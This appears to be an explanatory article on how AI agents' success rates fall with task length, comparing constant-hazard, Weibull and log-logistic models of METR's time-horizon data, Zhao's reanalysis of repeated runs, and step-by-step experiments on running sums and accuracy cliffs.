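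The 50% and 80% horizons had both doubled about every seven months, which Ord saw as further support for a constant hazard. They would grow this way if the hazard were constant during a task and halved every seven months from one generation of agents to the next. But they would also grow at the same rate as each other under any other curve that keeps its shape. If k stays at 0.6 while the Weibull scale s doubles, then T50, T80 and T99 all double too. The parallel growth is evidence that the curve's shape hasn't changed much over the years, but it doesn't show that the hazard is constant.

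Even Ord thought the results for people looked different. The people METR timed succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate should have dropped to about 0.4% at 12 hours, which is eight half-lives, but it was still above 20%. (Ord's paper predicts 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. Ord pointed out that the difference could also arise because the data pool people of different ability. Pooling can produce a falling hazard with people, just as Proschan showed it can with machines. Ord noted in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could also produce a falling hazard for an agent.

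### Hamilton's Weibull fits

In January 2026, Fergus (Gus) Hamilton formally analysed whether AI agents become more robust the longer they run. He got the idea from Peto's paradox, a puzzle about cancer rates. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, but it doesn't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals have evolved better ways to suppress errors.

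He fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. A shape parameter k of 1 would have supported Ord's constant hazard, but k was below 1 for every model and for people, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. The value of k was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Newer and larger models had a lower hazard at every task length (a larger s), but their hazard fell with length in much the same way as it did for older models (a similar k). He warned that the estimates for older models were unreliable, because those models failed at almost everything beyond the shortest tasks.

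Ord accepted the result in February because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter can always fit the data at least as well.

The agreement among fourteen models with k below 1 is much weaker evidence than fourteen independent experiments would be, though, because all the models were tested on the same tasks. METR had found an average correlation of about 0.73 between models in which tasks they could complete. An oddity in the tasks, such as a group of unusually hard short ones, will bend all the models' curves in the same direction.

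Ord also says that the values of k cluster around 0.6, the bottom of Hamilton's range for leading models. If an agent succeeds on half of all 4-hour tasks, k = 0.6 gives it a 35% chance of success at 8 hours. At the top of the range, k = 0.9 gives 27%, close to the 25% given by Ord's original model, in which agents have a half-life.

The human k of 0.37 is the hardest to interpret. Taken at face value, it means that people do better on long tasks, and worse on short ones, than agents with the same 50% horizon. If that horizon were 4 hours, people would succeed on 31% of 16-hour tasks, compared with 20% for an agent with k = 0.6, but on only 66% of 1-hour tasks, compared with 74% for the agent. Hamilton suggested that someone who understands a task well enough to get past the first few minutes rarely fails later. But METR says that its testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task,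 and it computes each task's human time only from successful attempts. The human curve therefore measures people's success against their own successful times, so it isn't directly comparable with the agents' curves.

Claude Opus 4.5's results puzzled Ord because it had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A low k would explain that pattern, so he expected the model's k to be close to the human value. Its estimated k was instead similar to those of other agents, while its scale parameter was similar to that of people. Ord suspects that there isn't enough data on any individual model to trust such details.

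Hamilton saw the fits as encouraging evidence that agents don't accumulate errors during a run and that they succeed by overcoming problems. This interpretation depends on Zhao's prefix assumption, that the first hour of a long task is as risky as a whole 1-hour task. Pass-or-fail grades at the end of a run can't confirm that assumption.

### Three curves through the same point

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic one, using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The Weibull scored better for seven AI models and the log-logistic for seven. When he analysed all the models together, the log-logistic scored slightly better.

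This tie doesn't help the constant hazard, because the log-logistic curve has a falling hazard as well. If we treat it as a survival curve, its hazard at length t is

h(t) = b × (1 − S(t)) / t

On long tasks nearly all runs fail, so 1 − S(t) is close to 1 and the hazard is close to b/t, which falls as t grows. When b is 1 or less, the hazard falls from the start. With b = 0.8 and a 50% horizon of 4 hours, it is 0.20 per hour at hour 1, 0.10 at hour 4 and 0.04 at hour 16. METR borrowed its method from exam scoring, where the same kind of curve relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the question's difficulty. With this curve, METR's fits could not have shown a hazard that keeps rising on long tasks, even if the agents had one.

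The three curves can be compared for an agent that succeeds on half of all 4-hour tasks:

| | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Log-logistic, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T80 | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 42 minutes |
| T99 | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Success at 16 hours | 6% | 20% | 25% |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves nearly agree on T80 and give fairly similar success rates for 16-hour tasks. If either is right, the exponential curve overestimates success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Someone who required 99% reliability would hand over tasks of up to 3.5 minutes under Ord's original exponential model, but only up to 12 seconds under the Weibull.

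The Weibull and log-logistic curves also give different 99% horizons (T99). Ord, going by Hamilton's fits, writes that the Weibull T99 is a twentieth of the log-logistic one, but in the table it is about a quarter. The gap depends very strongly on the fitted parameters. If b were 1.1 instead of 0.8, the log-logistic T99 would rise from 46 seconds to 3.7 minutes, and the Weibull T99 would be about an eighteenth of that. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he thinks the main lesson is that nobody knows the 99% horizons, which matter most for a lot of useful work.

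METR's data can't settle the question, and a moderately larger suite wouldn't either. In its note on limitations, METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The original suite had 66 tasks of 30 seconds or less, so a single wrong answer key would lower a perfect agent's score on them by 1.5 percentage points and reduce its measured 99% horizon to zero.

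Failures on very easy tasks also have a surprising influence on the rest of the curve. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon, the exponential curve predicts a 0.3% chance of failing a 1-minute task, the log-logistic 1.2% and the Weibull 2.6%. If the agent really fails 2 or 3% of such tasks, perhaps because it misreads an instruction, that is far more than the exponential curve predicts, and a fit will push k below 1. Engineers would call these failures infant mortality, but they are little evidence of how risky the fifth hour of a task is compared with the fourth.

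METR tested how much these easy failures affect its own curve by changing every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the curve steeper, so the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were better. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

### How much the curve matters near 50%

Most published horizons are 50% horizons, and the choice of formula affects these much less. In the same March note, METR refitted its data with about a dozen methods, including the Weibull curve and several that don't assume a formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives, which did not include Ord's exponential, cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

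Switching from the log-logistic to the Weibull curve changed the 50% and 80% horizons very little. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a 50% horizon of about 11 hours 10 minutes with the Weibull and 11 hours 59 minutes with the log-logistic. The 80% horizons are about 68 and 70 minutes, respectively. The two curves can differ by a factor of four or more at 99%, but they are almost indistinguishable in the range where most of the data lie.

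The choice of tasks has a larger effect than the choice of curve. METR puts the resulting uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction. When it left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, a bigger shift than any reasonable change of curve produced. A handful of RE-Bench tasks caused nearly all of this drop. For example, Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of them, while Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate.

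Errors in the human times also affect the curve's position and shape. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some 2-hour tasks will therefore be labelled as 6-hour tasks, and vice versa. These errors make success seem to fall more gradually than it really does, which lowers both b and k. They could account for part of the apparent decline in the hazard.

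To estimate the size of this effect, METR added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to the case of no errors. For Opus 4.6, this correction reduced the Weibull 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. The ratio of the two horizons implies a k of about 0.50 before the correction and 0.66 after it. If so, timing errors would explain about a third of the gap between the uncorrected k and 1. METR cautions against relying on these numbers, since adding a similar amount of error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon. But the direction of the bias is clear enough, so Hamilton's values of k are probably somewhat too low.

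A consistent error in the human times would change the half-lives but not k. If all the times were twice as long as they should be, every agent's half-life would be twice as long too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a consistent error as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

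### One slope for all agents

METR tested each curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and predicting how the agent would do on the family left out. A log-logistic curve with the same steepness b for all agents predicted best. Giving each agent its own steepness, as METR does in its published results, made the predictions worse. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's standard curve.

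Nguyen and Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) repeated the comparison with 26 models and found that the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This fits Hamilton's finding that k is unrelated to model size. If agents as different as GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 have roughly the same slope, the slope may depend more on METR's tasks than on how any agent behaves as it works.

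Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the fixed formula for converting a task's human time into its difficulty for AI with a flexible curve, again shared by all models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that METR's 30-minute tasks are on average hardly any harder for AI than its 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Success rates based on the flexible curve beat the shared-slope version on all 12 measures, and much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

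The half-life rule fits those models badly. GPT-4o has a 50% horizon of about 6 minutes. If that were its half-life, its success rate would drop from 79% on 2-minute tasks to 3% on 30-minute tasks, yet difficulty barely changes over that range. If the flat stretch reflected hazard, an agent would run almost no risk of failing between minute 2 and minute 30, and then its risk would rise again. That would be a strange way for an agent to behave, and neither a Weibull nor a log-logistic curve can take that shape.

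A simpler explanation is that the tasks in that range happen to be about equally hard. The original METR paper reports something similar for the shortest tasks, where success rates jump between the single-step tasks of under a minute and the HCAST tasks. The two sets come from different sources and test different things.

Nguyen and Fithian treat the time a human needs for a task as a clue to how hard it is. Ord and Hamilton treat it as time during which the agent is exposed to risk. Both readings can fit the same curve of success against task length, but they differ on the risk facing an agent that has already worked for four hours without failing. On Hamilton's reading, its risk per hour is by then well below what it was at the start. If human time only indicates difficulty, the curve gives no reason to expect that drop.

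## Can success rates at different task lengths show how risk changes during a run?

Hamilton and Ord inferred a falling hazard from how success rates drop as tasks get longer. But tasks of the same length can differ in risk, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even when the risk within every task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task can help separate these explanations. They suggest that much of an agent's failure depends on which task it gets, and under some strong assumptions they are evidence against a falling hazard.

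### How constant hazards can look like a falling one

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on hard tasks and 8 hours on easy ones. Its hazard is constant on every task, at 0.69 per hour on the hard ones and 0.09 on the easy ones. Suppose also that half the tasks of every length are hard. A researcher who doesn't know which tasks are hard sees only the average success rate:

S(t) = ½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/8)

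The researcher can then calculate the pooled hazard by treating this average as the survival curve of a single kind of task.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Pooled success | Pooled hazard per hour | Hard tasks' share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.39 | 50% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 92% | 71% | 0.30 | 35% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 84% | 55% | 0.23 | 23% |
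| 4 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% | 0.14 | 8% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.8% |

The pooled hazard falls from 0.39 to 0.09 per hour, although the hazard is constant within each task. At very short lengths, hard and easy tasks contribute equally to the successes. At 8 hours, nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, so the pooled hazard is almost that of an easy task. A Weibull curve drawn through the 1-hour and 8-hour success rates has k = 0.67, which is within the range that Hamilton found for leading models.

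The pooled hazard is still the right forecast for someone who doesn't know which kind of task the agent has. If a run on an 8-hour task hasn't failed after 4 hours, there is a 92% chance that the task is an easy one, so the expected risk per hour has fallen. But the agent hasn't become more reliable. On a task known to be hard, the fifth hour is as risky as the first.

Proschan (2000) found this problem in the failures of air-conditioning systems in a fleet of jets (*Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, a reprint of his 1963 article). The pooled data seemed to show a falling failure rate, but each plane's failures followed an exponential curve, which implies a constant rate. The rates differed between planes. Proschan explained the pattern with a theorem that if no hazard in a mixture ever rises, the pooled hazard never rises. He warned that falling failure rates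 in other fields might also come from mixing exponentials.

Demographers see the same effect in death rates. The frailest people tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can level off or even fall while each person's risk keeps rising. Zhao traces the idea to 1979 work on individual frailty by Vaupel, Manton and Stallard and to Vaupel and Yashin's 1985 *Heterogeneity's Ruses*.

Ord acknowledged in a footnote to his 2025 paper that there might be such mixing among agents' tasks. He thought it important to address because every task could then have a constant hazard even if the average didn't show one. The Weibull fits that later changed his mind used pooled results, so they don't rule this out.

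### How much tasks of the same length differ

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much METR's tasks of the same length vary in difficulty for AI. In his model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount that differs from task to task. He found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For example, some 10-minute tasks are as hard for AI as a typical 47-minute task.

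Differences of this size would be enough to explain Hamilton's results. If every task had a constant hazard, and the hazards varied this much between tasks, a Weibull curve fitted around the 50% horizon would have a k of roughly 0.6.

Moss also used the spread to criticise METR's 80% horizons. An 80% horizon could be the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty, or on a task picked at random. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his model gave 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty and less than 1 minute for a random one, while METR reported 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR was reporting horizons for tasks of average difficulty, and that these overstated what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten.

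A METR researcher replied to Moss that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, because it fits the curve to every run on every task of a given length. Moss agreed that he had described the method wrongly. A statistician who works with METR then reported that a similar statistical model they had built gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because Moss had included tasks that METR had never timed people on. If METR guesses that one of these tasks takes an hour when it takes three, the task looks like an unusually hard 1-hour task.

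The real differences in difficulty may therefore be smaller than a factor of 4.7. But both these differences and errors in the task lengths lower k, so k can be low even if the hazard does not fall within a task.

### Why a more precise curve wouldn't settle the question

Zhao, in the November 2026 preprint that names the prefix assumption, works out which hazards could lie behind a given curve. His model gives each task a frailty Z, a number that multiplies the hazard throughout the task. A task with Z = 2 is twice as risky at every point as a task with Z = 1. The chance of success on a task of length t is

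exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

All tasks have the same shape k, which describes how the hazard changes within each task. Only Z differs between tasks, and the pooled curve averages over all values of Z.

In the simplest case, k is 1, so every task has a constant hazard, and Z follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. Averaging over Z gives

∫ exp(−z) × exp(−z × t/s) dz = 1 / (1 + t/s)

The result is METR's log-logistic curve with steepness b = 1 and a 50% horizon of s. An agent whose hazard stays constant during each task could therefore produce this curve exactly.

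Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with steepness b can come from any within-task k that is at least b. If b is 0.8, for example, the hazard within tasks could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the curve would be the same. The larger k is, the more the tasks must differ from one another to produce the same curve.

The curve gives only a minimum for k, because mixing tasks of different difficulty can flatten a curve but cannot make it steeper. The same is true of Weibull curves, so a fitted k of 0.6, like those that persuaded Ord, means only that k within tasks is at least 0.6. Zhao also simulated tasks whose hazards were constant during each task but differed greatly between tasks, and a Weibull curve fitted to the pooled results had k = 0.53. Testing agents on thousands more tasks would measure the pooled curve more precisely but would not narrow the range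 of possible hazards.

A curve with b above 1 is more informative, because in this model only a rising hazard can produce it. An agent's b is above 1 when its 80% horizon is more than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio is almost exactly a quarter. Zhao estimated b above 1 for 15 of 32 models in METR's older data, including 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5, but for only 1 of 20 models in the newer data. Many of his estimates are close to 1, and he gives no margins of error.

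### What repeated runs add

Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on one of METR's tasks had the same result in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on the length of the task, the figure should have been about 60%.

Even the expected figure is high, because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. Runs of the same task should rarely all have the same result near an agent's 50% horizon. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every run of a task, five runs would all succeed or all fail only about 6% of the time.

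Extra agreement between runs of the same task is a sign that tasks differ in ways that their length doesn't capture. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) proposes measuring it by comparing the rate at which several runs all succeed with the single-run success rate raised to the power of the number of runs. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent passes 71% of runs on 1-hour tasks. If all those tasks were equally risky, it would pass the same task twice in a row 50% of the time. It actually does so 54.5% of the time, because most of its double successes are on easy tasks.

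A gap of this kind can occur with a falling, constant or rising hazard. To tell these apart, Zhao compares the double successes with single successes on longer tasks. On a task with frailty Z, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is the single-run chance squared:

exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k)

Squaring the chance doubles the cumulative hazard. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long also doubles it, since (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k = 2 × (t/s)^k. This is true whatever the value of Z, so it is also true of the average over all tasks:

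P(two successes at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If we plot success rate against the number of times the task length has doubled, the curve for passing both of two runs is the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings toward shorter tasks. With a constant hazard (k = 1), the shift is one doubling, so passing a 1-hour task twice is as likely as passing a 2-hour task once. The equivalent single task is 3.2 hours long if k = 0.6 and 1.4 hours long if k = 2.

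The test works on the example above. The agent passes a 1-hour task twice in a row 54.5% of the time, the same as its success rate on single runs of 2-hour tasks. A researcher could infer from this that k is 1 without knowing anything about the two kinds of task, even though the pooled hazard falls steeply.

The more the runs agree, the higher the estimated k. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, it is just as likely to pass twice as once, so there is no shift and k is infinite. Nguyen and Fithian's 83% is therefore a sign that the test will favour high values of k, and Zhao cites it as the information his method uses.

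Another analysis of METR's data found a similar pattern with four runs. According to Zhao, Merlet Echavarría's *The Reliability Gap* (2026) compared the 50% horizon for a single run with the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. The four-run horizon was about 2.3 times shorter in the older data and 2.4 times shorter in the newer. It would be 4 times shorter with a constant hazard and about 10 times shorter with k = 0.6. The observed ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría used them to measure unreliability and drew no conclusion about the hazard. Both analyses use METR's runs, so they aren't independent evidence.

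### The reanalysis of METR's runs

METR has released two sets of individual runs, an older one with about 41,600 runs on the original suite and a newer one with about 24,000 on the enlarged suite. The two sets have 155 tasks in common. Zhao estimated 1/k for each model with at least two runs on at least 60 tasks, leaving 33 models in the older set and 20 in the newer. He repeated each estimate on 1,000 random resamples of the task families to get 95% intervals. An interval entirely above 1 would mean a falling hazard, and one entirely below 1 would mean a rising hazard.

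He found no model in either set whose interval was entirely above 1, even when he restricted the tasks or weighted them differently. He says this failure to find a falling hazard isn't evidence against one. The repeated null results also overlap heavily because they come from the same runs.

Zhao then looked at the strongest models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes. A server fault could make several runs fail together if METR launched them at the same time. The runs would then agree for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, which would make 1/k too low and the hazard seem to rise. To avoid this, he compared only runs from different batches, counting a gap of more than an hour between start times as the start of a new batch. These are the results for the older set:

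| Model | Estimated 1/k | 95% interval | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 | 2.7 |
| o3 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 | 4.1 |

All five intervals are below 1, so in this model the hazard rises in all five cases. GPT-5 was about as likely to pass a 60-minute task twice as to pass a 74-minute task once. If the hazard were constant, the single task would have been 120 minutes long.

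The results from the newer set are less clear. It includes ten of the strongest models, and nine of them have intervals below 1 when Zhao uses every pair of runs. Only five have enough runs in different batches, and three of those have intervals below 1. None of the ten has an interval below 1 when he keeps only tasks whose length METR measured by timing people. The same is true of the six models he could test on tasks with estimated times.

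Using fewer tasks makes the intervals wider, which may be part of the reason, but the estimates also moved. The median 1/k across all eligible models, strong and weak, was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. So the full set gave a stronger sign of a rising hazard than either part did.

Combining tasks that have measured human times with tasks that have estimated ones may have created some of the effect. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimated times, so the mix changes with task length. Zhao shows that a changing mix can raise or lower 1/k. He names this and errors in the human times as possible explanations, but he hasn't established which is responsible.

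### What the result depends on

Zhao lists several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task are independent of one another. Using different batches removes only the agreement that comes from launching runs together.
- Frailty varies between tasks in the same way at every length.
- METR's choice of which tasks to run again had nothing to do with how hard they were at a given length.
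- The mix of task sources doesn't distort the shift.
- The pooled success curve is log-logistic.
- An 8-hour task carries the same risk in its first hour as a 1-hour task does, which is the prefix assumption.

The log-logistic curve is a weakness because it cannot fit the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. When Zhao replaced it with a curve constrained only to fall with task length, every interval included 1, so the results were largely uninformative. However, he does not need to assume the Weibull form, because the shift must be at least one doubling if the average hazard from the start of a task never rises with length.

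Random errors in the human times probably don't explain the rising hazard, because they normally make 1/k too high, which would hide a rise. When Zhao tried to correct for these errors, the median 1/k for the strongest models dropped from 0.39 to 0.34 in the older set and from 0.52 to 0.43 in the newer one.

The paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Zhao reports that AI assistants, mainly Claude, derived much of the mathematics, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. He says he checked the proofs and results himself. The rule about two successes takes only a few lines, and readers can verify it by hand. The reanalysis is harder to check because it depends on many choices about which runs and tasks to include, but Zhao has published his code so others can repeat the analysis.

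Even if all the numbers are right, the prefix assumption may be wrong, and k may be above 1 only because difficulty grows faster than human time. An 8-hour task may require an idea that no 1-hour task requires, and an agent without it may go wrong in the first ten minutes. The hazard would then be high at the start of the run and low afterwards, but the pass-or-fail results could give a k well above 1.

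The size of the estimates makes this explanation more plausible. Suppose GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing a particular 2-hour task, and its hazard rises during the task as steeply as a k of 3.3 implies. It would then have a 93% chance of getting through the first hour, but only about a 0.1% chance of getting through 4 hours of the same work. It is hard to see what could make an agent deteriorate so quickly, whereas a sharp limit on how hard a task it can do would produce the same numbers.

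### Bad luck or the wrong task?

In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail. If agents failed mostly through bad luck, runs of tasks near an agent's horizon would usually have mixed results. The agreement between runs suggests that much of the failure depends on whether the agent can do the particular task, so trying again often doesn't help.

A task's general difficulty explains only part of this agreement. Nguyen and Fithian had to allow for more agreement between an agent's runs on a task than the task's difficulty and the agent's overall ability would predict. An agent may have particular strengths and gaps, such as knowing one programming library well and another badly.

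When every run of a task fails, the data show only a row of failures, not when each run failed. The agent might misread the instructions in the first minute every time, which would be infant mortality, or it might reach the same obstacle after three hours every time, which would give a late peak in the hazard.

Agents are also less consistent when they repeat tasks from some other tests. *ORAgentBench* (2026) uses 107 tasks from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in the Claude Code harness, attempted each task three times. It solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 every time. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time. Princeton researchers who track agent reliability also find that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently.

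These results are closer to METR's than they might seem. In *ORAgentBench* the agent failed 60 tasks on all three attempts, so all three attempts had the same result on 74 of the 107 tasks, or 69%. Chance still decided the outcome on the other 33. How much chance matters therefore depends on the tasks and the agent, and METR's 83% shouldn't be taken as a general property of AI agents.

Mahendrakar's *Three Hazards under One Horizon* (2026) recommends publishing the success rate on every task, which would make these differences visible. It argues that Ord's constant-hazard model, models in which each step gets riskier, and METR's log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. It also argues that the choice between them hardly affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast about high reliability.

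### Cutting one task at several lengths

Zhao proposes nested prefixes, in which each short task is the first part of a longer one. These would show how risk changes during a run. For example, researchers could take an 8-hour programming job, write tests for what the program should do after 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours of human work, and run an agent many times at each length.

Because all the runs are on one task, easy tasks can't be mixed with hard ones. If the agent got through the first hour 80% of the time, each shape would predict different results at the later points:

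| Length | k = 0.6 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 64% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 60% | 41% | 3% |
| 8 hours | 46% | 17% | under 0.1% |

With 20 runs at each length, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That many runs is enough to tell k = 0.6 from k = 2 on a single task, but telling either from k = 1 would take more runs or more tasks. Researchers would also have to estimate k separately for each task before averaging, since pooling the success rates would bring back the original problem.

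A rising hazard in this experiment could still mean that the later hours of the job are harder. To check, researchers could start some runs at hour 4 with correct, human-made files and a clear context, and compare them with runs that reached hour 4 on their own. If both groups failed equally often in the fifth hour, the work at that stage would be the likely cause. If the full runs failed more often, the agent's earlier work or its cluttered context must have made things worse. Zhao similarly suggests inserting errors into runs to see whether agents recover or make more mistakes.

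Such tasks are hard to design. A half-finished program may have nothing that a test can grade, and an agent told it has only an hour's work to do may take shortcuts that would cause trouble later. It is much easier to vary the length of simple artificial tasks and score every step, and several groups have done so.

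## What do experiments that follow a run step by step find?

In simple repetitive tasks, language models usually make mistakes at a higher rate as the task gets longer, partly because earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes and partly because later steps are harder. In more realistic tasks, the mistake that ruins a run often comes early but becomes visible only near the end. The failure rate in the same runs can therefore appear to fall (infant mortality) if researchers count the original mistake as the failure, or to rise (wear-out) if they count the moment it becomes visible.

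### A running sum

Long tasks usually mix planning with execution. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests execution alone by giving models the plan and every fact they need. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

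The experiments used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models were told to answer without writing out their working. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant 1% chance of error per turn would do so 86% of the time.

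The first turn is a little too easy to serve as a baseline, because the model only has to add a number to zero. By turn 100 the total is typically in the hundreds, so some of the early drop may come from the sums getting harder.

Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. They count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. Turn accuracy can therefore fall without the hazard rising, since the hazard covers only runs that have made no mistake so far. For example, if a model errs on 2% of turns until its first mistake and on 10% of turns after that, its hazard stays at 2%. But its average turn accuracy falls from 98% on the first turn to 93% on turn 50 and 91% on turn 100, because more runs contain a mistake by then.

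Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers by rewriting the record of its previous answers to include errors at a chosen rate. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models were just as prone to self-conditioning.

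The runs with no planted errors give the closest measure of the hazard. In those runs, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, which points to a rising hazard. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer context. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, stayed nearly perfect up to turn 100. Their hazard of a first mistake barely rose over those turns, although they became less accurate once their record contained errors.

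But the reasoning versions of Qwen3, which write out their working before they answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the record were wrong as when all were right. Their working didn't refer back to those answers, which may explain why. Removing old turns from the context helped models that don't reason, but this only works for tasks like a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, because the checks used up context and contained mistakes of their own.

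Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, though stronger models have come out since. Each figure is a single point on a model's success curve, so it doesn't show whether the hazard was constant or rising. If GPT-5's hazard was constant, its chance of error was about 1 in 10,000 per step, and its success rate would fall to 50% at about 6,800 steps. If its hazard rose with k = 2, its success rate would fall to 50% at about 3,800 steps.

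The running-sum task leaves out most of what agents do, and one wrong total counts as failure even if the model later corrects it. To see whether self-conditioning occurs elsewhere, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent tests. They judged that something similar happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (general questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

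### The accuracy cliff

In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the answer a model had to give. In their simplest task, a model replaces every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, and the whole string must be right. The other tasks are adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, without tools and usually on 100 problems at each length.

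If each symbol carried the same independent risk of failure, the success rate would fall exponentially with length. Hou and colleagues rejected this hypothesis for all 19 combinations of model and task. Success rates stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than exponentially, a pattern they call an accuracy cliff. The length at which the success rate fell to 50% ranged from 7 to 344 symbols, far below the models' context limits.

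Of four formulas fitted to the cliff, a "stretched exponential", which is the Weibull curve under another name, was the best on 14 of the 19 curves. The cumulative hazard grew more than proportionally with length, so k was above 1. But all four formulas fitted about equally well and agreed closely on where success reached 50%.

This result could come from a rising hazard, but it doesn't establish one, because Hou and colleagues measured success against the total length of the string and not where in the string the errors fell. The task does come close to satisfying Zhao's prefix assumption, since the hundredth letter is no harder to replace than the first. But a longer string might still make the model less careful from the first letter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 90% of 50-letter strings right and 43% of 100-letter strings. With a rising hazard, it might get through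 the first 50 letters of the longer string 90% of the time and the next 50 only 48% of the time. If it were less careful throughout, it might get through each half 66% of the time, which also gives about 43% for the whole string.

Hou and colleagues' formula for the cliff fits the second account, because the error rate at every position depends on the length of the whole string. Their raw records may help to decide between the two accounts. The models answered ten problems in each reply, so researchers could check whether the tenth answer contains more errors than the first.

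Splitting a task improved the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied its symbol strings in parts and then joined them, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Under Ord's constant-hazard model, splitting the work should make no difference. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash lost much of the benefit because it made mistakes when it joined the parts.

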